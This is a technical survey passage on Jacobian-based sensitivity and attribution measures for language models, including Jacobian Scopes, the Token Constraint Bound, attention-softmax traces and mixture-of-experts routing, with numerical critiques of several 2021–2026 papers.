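For functions with a yes-or-no answer, this measure is the standard discrete sensitivity, the number of positions where changing one symbol flips the answer. PARITY, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, has sensitivity $n$ on every string of length $n$. FIRST, which asks whether the first bit is a one, has sensitivity 1. Because the measure is defined only in terms of tokens, it can be used to compare architectures. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that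 transformers learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older recurrent design, when both had almost no training error.

Low sensitivity isn't the same as simplicity, though. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) notes that PARITY is as sensitive as a function can be, yet a two-state automaton can compute it.

The result of a substitution test depends heavily on the replacements. A random token usually turns the sentence into nonsense, so the test measures how the model responds to nonsense. Replacements from another language model are more natural, but they introduce that model's biases. Redundancy can also hide sensitivity, because replacing one of two mentions of a fact may change nothing. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) gives a broader definition that addresses this by counting separate groups of positions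 that change the output when altered together.

Testing every possible substitution of one token takes too much compute for long texts. With 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, there are about 128 million such substitutions, so one has to test a sample. When two models split words into tokens differently, replacing whole words gives a fairer comparison than replacing tokens.

### Output positions, text length and vocabulary

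A language model predicts the next token at every position, using only the tokens up to that position. The table gives the size of the embedding Jacobian of Llama-3.1-8B, which has width 4,096, for a 1,000-token text.

| Output | Entries | Memory in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at all positions | 525 trillion | 2,100 TB |
| Logits at the last position | 525 billion | 2.1 TB |
| Final hidden state at the last position | 17 billion | 67 GB |

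*Chaos in reason* (2026) says that the full-sequence Jacobian requires too much memory, and instead computes exact Jacobians for one part of a transformer block at a time. This shows which parts amplify small input changes the most, but the norms of these Jacobians don't determine the norm of the whole network's Jacobian.

The logits at one position are $W$ times the final hidden state, so their Jacobian is $WJ$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of that hidden state. If a square matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = W^\top W$, then $\|RJ\|_F = \|WJ\|_F$. Backpropagating each row of $R$ therefore gives the exact norm in 4,096 backward passes, instead of the 128,256 needed to backpropagate each logit separately.

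A single backward pass can cover all output positions if each has its own random probe. The squared gradient length at input position $t$ then estimates that token's squared influence summed over all later predictions. This total tends to be larger for early tokens, because the first of 1,000 tokens can affect 1,000 predictions and the last can affect only one. Setting all but one of the output probes to zero isolates one prediction.

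Longer texts can have smaller norms for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. If an attention layer averages $n$ vectors, its spectral norm is $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 10,000. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows a similar result for substitutions. If $\varepsilon$ in the normalization is positive, the sensitivity of every string under a given transformer falls to zero once strings are long enough, so the transformer cannot compute even FIRST in the limit.

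*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that transformers learn FIRST well at practical lengths, although earlier bounds on the influence of one symbol made it look difficult. Layer normalization, or attention scores that grow with the length of the text, can overcome those bounds. The two results are compatible because a limit does not determine behavior at any particular length. Comparisons between models should use texts of equal length and report that length in tokens.

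Vocabulary size affects the Jacobian norm as the number of classes does in a classifier. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has 128,256, so if every logit's gradient had the same length in both models, Llama 3's Jacobian would have twice the Frobenius norm. Some rows of $W$ may also be padding that no text uses. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* reports that such rows had a mean probability below 0.0000003 but still affected the singular values. Dropping them before computing a logit norm makes sense.

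Using the final hidden state as the output avoids the vocabulary but introduces another arbitrary scale, because dividing the hidden state by $c$ and multiplying $W$ by $c$ leaves every logit unchanged. The factor can differ between coordinates, since the final normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain that one can move into $W$.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score how much each token in a prompt influences the next prediction. Let $y$ be the final hidden state at the last position, after normalization, and $J_t$ its Jacobian with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a chosen direction $v$, the score is $\|v^\top J_t\|$. Backpropagating the single number $v \cdot y$ gives the scores of all tokens in one pass. There are three variants:

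- Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ for a target token, so the score is the gradient length of that token's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the unit direction in which a change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses $y/\|y\|$, so the score is the gradient length of $\|y\|$. A longer $y$ multiplies all the logits, like a lower temperature.

Fisher Scope starts from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so its first derivative at the original prompt is zero. The leading term for an embedding step $\delta$ is quadratic:

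$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\,\delta, \qquad F = W^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W .$$

If $F$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $u_i$, the average over random directions is proportional to $\sum_i \lambda_i \|u_i^\top J_t\|^2$. Fisher Scope keeps only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. On Llama-3.2 1B, using up to 256 eigenvectors improved the results only slightly.

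To test the scores, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The best Scope beat the best established method significantly in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, but many of the gains are small. For Llama-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the summary score was −1.32 for Fisher Scope, −1.28 for the older method of multiplying the gradient by the embedding, and −0.26 for random tokens. The comparison also favors the new method because the best of three Scopes was picked on the same passages used to test it. The results are strong evidence that gradients find tokens the model relies on, but weaker evidence that the new variants are much better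 than the old ones.

The embedding scale is harmless here, because the scores rank tokens within one prompt. Saturation is a subtler issue. With two candidate tokens,

$$F = p_1 p_2\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top ,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their rows of $W$. A larger margin shrinks $p_1p_2$, but the unit eigenvector stays the same, so the Fisher score needn't fall at all. It can rank the tokens behind a confident prediction but doesn't show whether the prediction would move. Multiplying the score by $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$ restores that information. Semantic Scope doesn't saturate, but it includes any shift common to all logits.

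A more basic problem with Temperature Scope is that the size of its scores depends partly on how the model's weights are parameterized. The tested models use RMS normalization, whose output, before the learned gains are applied, has length $\sqrt d$ for every input, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Any variation in $\|y\|$ therefore comes from differences between the gains. Moving the gains into $W$ would leave every prediction unchanged but reduce every token's Temperature score to nearly zero. The score did well in the tests, so the unequal gains evidently carry useful information.

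The researchers also observed high scores for the earliest tokens in a time-series example. They attribute these scores to attention sinks, the tendency of many attention heads to put weight on the first tokens whatever those tokens are.

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, differentiate the probabilities with respect to the final hidden state $h$. Only the output layer lies between the two, so the norm has a closed form and needs no backward pass:

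$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i - \mu\|^2, \qquad \mu = \sum_j p_j w_j .$$

Their Token Constraint Bound is $1/\|J\|_F$. They describe it as the largest disturbance of the hidden state that the prediction can withstand.

This bound again uses the probability Jacobian, so saturation makes it very large. On one school mathematics problem, a prompt that led Llama-3.1-8B to the right answer gave a bound of 8.2 and a margin of 3.25 between the top two tokens. A prompt that led to a wrong answer gave a bound of 49,450 and a margin of 11.29. The paper calls this second prediction confidently and stably wrong.

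The margin accounts for the size of the larger bound. With two candidates the formula becomes $1/(\sqrt2\,p_1p_2\|w_1 - w_2\|)$, which is $56{,}600/\|w_1 - w_2\|$ at a margin of 11.29. A distance of 1.14 between the two rows reproduces the reported value. But the logits are exactly linear in $h$, so the two tokens tie after a step of

$$\frac{11.29}{1.14} \approx 9.9 .$$

A disturbance of length 10, rather than 49,450, can therefore change the prediction. If the rows for the other prompt are equally far apart, its distance is 2.8. The wrong answer is then about 3.5 times as robust as the right one, rather than 6,000 times. The margin distance requires no more computation than the bound and avoids saturation.

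The bound can also be large for uncertain predictions. With $m$ equally likely tokens at distance $R$ from their mean, the bound equals $\sqrt m/R$. On 309 varied prompts, its correlation with the effective number of candidate tokens was 0.95. On 360 prompts with confident predictions, that correlation was only 0.08, while its correlation with the margin was 0.62. A large bound alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a prediction is confident or uncertain.

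The bound may still help in choosing prompts. Selecting prompts for a high bound gave a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes to the prompt, compared with 40% for selecting by the probability of the target answer. These results don't include selection by margin, which would be the obvious comparison.

### The trace of the attention softmax

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the softmax inside the attention heads. If a head gives weights $p_i$ to the tokens, the trace of the softmax derivative is

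$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

An ordinary forward pass already computes these weights. The method averages the trace over tokens and heads and treats a high value as a sign of a wrong answer. The rationale is that training stabilizes the attention patterns it relies on, and that a head with a small trace is stable because further updates would barely change it.

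For widely spread attention, the trace is a poor guide to how easily the weights move:

| Attention weights | Trace | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Two tokens, equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 tokens, equal | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

A head that attends equally to 1,000 tokens is the most sensitive of the three when measured by the trace, but the least sensitive when measured by the spectral norm. The largest possible trace also rises with the number of tokens, so traces from texts of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

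Ostmeier and colleagues tested the link to training on five checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. On questions the model had just learned, the trace fell by 0.0035 more than on the control questions, a statistically clear but very small difference. They acknowledge that the trace leaves out the size of the gradient that reaches a head during training.

The trace is a reasonably good predictor of whether an answer is correct. Across five datasets and five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best competing score that needed no training. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the entropy of the output tokens did better. The trace also doesn't measure sensitivity to the input, because a saturated head has a trace near zero even if a different token would redirect its attention completely,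 as in the example with 10 and −10.

### Kernels, memory and precision

Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing the full attention matrix. They include hand-written backward passes, so VJPs work, but they often lack forward-mode derivatives and second derivatives. With kernels that lack both, power iteration fails at its first JVP, and the double-backward trick can't replace that JVP because it needs second derivatives. A training penalty on the Jacobian needs them too.

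Switching to the library's plain attention code usually solves this but uses more memory. With 32 heads, the attention weights in 32-bit arithmetic take up 8.6 GB per layer for 8,192 tokens and 0.13 GB for 1,000. A method that uses only VJPs can keep the fast kernel. In a model of width 4,096, computing the exact singular values for the hidden state at one output position takes 4,096 backward passes and 67 MB to store $JJ^\top$.

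Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues switched off the gradients for the weights and timed one example on an NVIDIA RTX A4000. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. At that speed, 4,096 backward passes take under two minutes.

Language models usually run in bfloat16, which can make derivatives inaccurate even when the method for computing them is exact. Repeating a few prompts in 32-bit arithmetic can reveal this error, though an 8-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB for its weights at that precision. Models that round their activations to integers have a true derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the software has to substitute an artificial one.

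### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores several alternative feed-forward networks for each token and runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ its weight. Automatic differentiation treats the set of chosen experts as fixed. It includes the gradual changes in $g_i$ and $E_i$, but not the jump when one expert replaces another. At the switch, the two experts have equal scores, so the jump has size $g_k\,\|E_k - E_{k+1}\|$.

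Suppose a layer runs one of two experts, whose outputs are 2 and −2, and multiplies the output by that expert's weight. If both weights are 0.5 at the point where the layer switches experts, the output jumps from 1 to −1 there, although the derivative on either side can be zero. A perturbation test with a step of 0.01 across that point gives a squared response of $2^2/0.01^2 = 40{,}000$.

Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove the problem. The share of inputs close enough to a switch shrinks in proportion to the step $\sigma$, but their squared response grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so the average grows as $1/\sigma$. A sweep over step sizes may therefore have no plateau even in exact arithmetic. A clearer report gives both the response with the clean run's experts held fixed and the share of tokens whose experts change at a stated noise level. Some implementations also limit how many tokens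 each expert accepts from a batch. One text can then change the routing of another, so each text needs its own run.

### The largest models measured

Published measurements cover quite large models, but they are of different quantities. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians for four models, the largest being Qwen3-14B, on 96 prompts from 16 datasets. These Jacobians run from the middle block, rather than the embeddings, to the last block. It also averaged the matrices entry by entry. The norm of the average matrix is at most the average norm and can be much smaller, because opposite signs cancel. For example, the one-by-one Jacobians 5 and −5 average to zero, although their average norm is 5.

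*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian for models with up to 70 billion parameters. This differs from the ordinary Jacobian because it holds factors such as attention weights and normalization scales constant, so that multiplying the matrix by the embeddings reproduces the model's output. For the activation function $x/(1+e^{-x})$ at $x = -1$, the detached slope is 0.27 and the ordinary derivative is 0.07.

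| Work | Quantity | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| *Jacobian Scopes* | VJPs to the embeddings | 4 billion |
| *Beyond Confidence* | Probabilities by last hidden state | 8 billion |
| *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* | Exact, middle to last block | 14 billion |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Attention softmax trace | 32 billion |
| *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* | Detached Jacobian | 70 billion |

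Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studied Claude models with the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged Jacobians to interpret intermediate representations. These models may well be larger than any in the table, but Anthropic doesn't publish their size. An independent reproduction, *JLence*, ran the method on a laptop for open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians agreed with finite differences to within about 1% to 2%.
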